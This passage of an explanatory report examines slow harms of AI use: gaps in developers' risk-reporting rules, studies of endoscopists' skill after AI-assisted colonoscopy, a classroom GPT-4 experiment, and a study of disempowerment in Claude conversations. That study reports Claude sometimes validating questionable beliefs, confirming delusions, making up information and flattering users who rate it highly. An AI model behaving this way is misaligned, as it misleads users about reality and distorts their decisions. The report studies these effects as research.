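| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | Last fully assessed model | Yes, after six months at most |
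| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Total risk of its released models | Probably, in a report every three to six months |
| EU Code of Practice | Whether the model's risk is still acceptable | Probably, for the developer's most capable models |
| EU one-third test | Computing power used for a modification | Usually not |
| SB 53's reports on modified models | The developer's own definition | Only if it counts from the last reported version |

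"Yes" only requires the developer to assess the accumulated risk. The developer may misjudge that risk or decide that the benefits justify it. Under Anthropic's current policy, for example, the company usually makes that decision itself. The AI Office can act against a provider that breaks EU law, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, a small sum for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

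Developers also report mainly on their own models. If five companies each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9 percent. All five could assess their own risk correctly without any of them reporting the larger figure. The AI Office receives reports from several developers, so it can better estimate the total, though the companies may measure risk in ways that are hard to combine.

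Most of these rules also concern disasters. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to the company's usage rules and research on social effects. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to a thousand separate suicides would not meet that definition.

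## Measured slow effects of AI use

Doctors who perform colonoscopies keep records that can reveal slow harms, as joint registries do for hip implants. They pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates tend to get fewer cancers later.

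### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The clinics were taking part in a trial, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares 795 colonoscopies from about three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after, to test whether the doctors' own skill had changed. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

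The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4 percent afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, so any adenomas the doctors missed were probably mostly early ones.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software's prompts pay less attention without them, but they give reasons for doubt. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the second period. The clinics filled the free places from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The clinic with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7 percent,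 also had the largest fall, which may partly have been a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

The examinations with AI make explanations other than lost skill, such as a change in patients, more plausible. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, no more than before it was introduced. In randomised trials, such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Lost skill could explain the low figure only if it cancelled the software's whole benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors in the unaided groups had already lost some skill.

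### Later studies of the same skill

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

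| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors. After both groups stopped using it, neither differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall of about 5 percentage points, so the trial makes a large lasting loss unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

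The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may lose some skill while they use AI and regain it afterwards. But their trial had no comparison group that never used the software, so ordinary learning over about two years could have hidden a loss among the less experienced doctors.

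A Japanese hospital provides evidence closer to the Polish situation because it installed the software in only half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without it between 2021 and 2023. In the examinations without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. The study covered 53 doctors and was not randomised, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years.

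The Polish result is therefore an unconfirmed warning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in that study. Replying to letters about it, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

In one of those letters, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other tasks, such as making sure they see the whole bowel wall. This becomes unsafe only if nobody can take over when the AI fails or misleads. They want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule regular practice with it switched off. A hospital that did this could notice a loss of skill and probably reverse it.

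People who train with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials covering 3,158 patients. It supports the claim in its title, but identifies the doctors' later performance without AI as the most important open question.

In an experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Compared with students who practised without AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam, which everyone took without AI. Teachers who looked only at the practice scores would have missed this loss. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided it.

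### Warning signs in conversations with Claude

No exam measures whether people's judgement gets worse when they ask a chatbot about their private lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for warning signs in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two authors had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

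The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what somebody values, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would have such an effect. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

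| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe | Share rated severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over some important decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% |

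Moderate cases were much more common than severe ones. At least one kind of potential was moderate or severe in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health, and less than 1 percent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had apparently adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of it. In 0.018 percent, users had acted on Claude's advice in a way that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 48,000 cases of the first kind and 18,000 of the second.

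The real rates could be higher, because many people never return to the chatbot to report what happened. But classification errors could inflate such low rates. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05 percent even if no conversations were harmful. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. Other chatbots may have quite different rates.

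### A rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose during the year, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10 percent. Signs of actual harm increased in the summer and declined at the end of the period.

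People had begun to talk to Claude more about personal matters, which can explain at most part of the increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it developed over several months, so the new models probably weren't the only cause. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

Even general improvement in the models could produce such a trend. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and 300 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model eliminates 200 of those complaints, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 3 to 3.75 percent, although the number of such conversations is still 30. Sharma and colleagues say this kind of shift is possible and do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

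### Why ratings would not correct the harm

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. A customer who likes a conversation has no reason to complain or cancel a subscription, so the developer loses nothing. The harmful behaviour may even spread if the developer trains its next model on such ratings or if satisfied users recommend the product.

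When there were signs of actual harm, users who had acted against their own values, or adopted value judgements that were not their own, gave a thumbs up much less often than average, but those who had adopted false beliefs still gave one more often than average. Ratings can therefore help a developer correct harms that people come to regret, but they reward a chatbot for convincing someone of something false. In laboratory work on sycophancy, people also rated flattering replies highly.

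This evidence is incomplete because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, which may have included plenty of useful help.

Developers don't have to follow ratings directly, either. Anthropic uses *preference models*, which score possible answers during training. Sharma and colleagues had a standard preference model choose from up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers. Its choices did not much change the share of disempowering answers, so it did not amplify the fault, as raw ratings might have, but it did little to remove it.

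Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should judge advice by its results, such as whether a damaged relationship recovers, rather than by users' approval. This would measure harm more directly, but developers would have to ask people about their lives weeks later. Kazeev and Phan also concede that users will switch from an assistant that scolds them to one that doesn't.

### Reliance and similar ideas

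Sharma and colleagues cite two longer randomised trials from 2025, led by Hannah Rose Kirk and Lennart Luettgau, that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being from sustained contact with AI. In Luettgau's trial of 2,302 British participants, 75 percent of those who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks later, they were neither better nor worse off than people who had chatted with it about hobbies. So people can follow AI advice without obvious lasting harm, at least over a few weeks.

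In another 2025 trial, by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, those who had used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

AI can also make people's ideas more alike, even if it helps each person. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) found that essays people wrote with a model trained on human feedback were less varied than essays people wrote alone. A model without that training did not have this effect, so developers may be able to avoid it. Qinghan Liu and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students and found that the ideas of those using ChatGPT became increasingly similar over several days. A month later, when these students worked without ChatGPT, their ideas were still unusually similar. This is one of the few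 signs of a lasting effect, but it comes from a very small group.

### Who would notice, sue or pay

| Possible effect | Who would notice? | Who could sue? | Who would lose money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors find fewer growths without AI | A clinic that measures unaided performance | A patient with a missed cancer, but the link to AI would be hard to prove | The clinic or its insurer, if the patient wins |
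| Users adopt false beliefs | Relatives, or a developer that searches its records | The user or family, usually after a crisis | The developer, if it loses a lawsuit |
| Users regret acting on AI advice | The users themselves | The users, but most losses are too small | The developer, if users leave |
| Users become dependent | Relatives, or a developer that studies heavy use | Users or state attorneys general, if they can show harm | Probably nobody at first |
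| People's ideas become more alike | Researchers who compare many people's work | Probably nobody | Businesses that sell original work |

By Shavell's tests, individual lawsuits are a poor remedy for most of these effects, because victims are unlikely to sue. The company that sells the AI may profit from the harm. A clinic whose doctors perform worse without the software has more reason to renew its contract, and a dependent user is less likely to cancel a subscription.

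### One fall, steady growth or compounding

Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated disempowerment compounds, because a person who acts on a false belief ends up in a situation that the belief helped create. This is plausible, and it resembles how correction weakens across whole societies in the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. But Sharma and colleagues could not test it, because they did not follow users from one conversation to the next.

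As in the stock model, early measurements may not show whether an effect happens once, grows steadily or compounds. Suppose a clinic's unaided detection rate falls by 6 percentage points in the first three months. The table shows the total fall if it then stops, continues at the same pace or doubles every three months.

| Time since AI arrived | One-off fall | Steady fall | Compounding fall |
|---|---|---|---|
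| 3 months | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| 6 months | 6 points | 12 points | 12 points |
| 9 months | 6 points | 18 points | 24 points |

Budzyń and colleagues have data only for the first row, so their results fit all three columns. The Norwegian trial gives some evidence against a decline that keeps growing after doctors stop using AI, but it cannot show what happens if they continue. The Japanese study covers continued use and found no decline.

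The Claude data, measured many times over a year, fit a gradual rise better than a single jump. They don't show whether the growth was steady or compounding, partly because the mix of users and topics also changed. The later drop in signs of actual harm doesn't fit simple compounding. None of these studies tested for a threshold, so they don't show how close any effect might be to one.

The closest thing to compounding appeared within single conversations. When Claude reinforced a distorted belief, the user often built on its answer and asked for more confirmation, and most of the patterns the researchers identified became more extreme during the conversation. When users handed over value judgements or actions, the conversations mostly stayed at the same level. Researchers would have to follow the same people across many conversations, including people who stop using the chatbot, to learn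 whether false beliefs keep growing over weeks or months.
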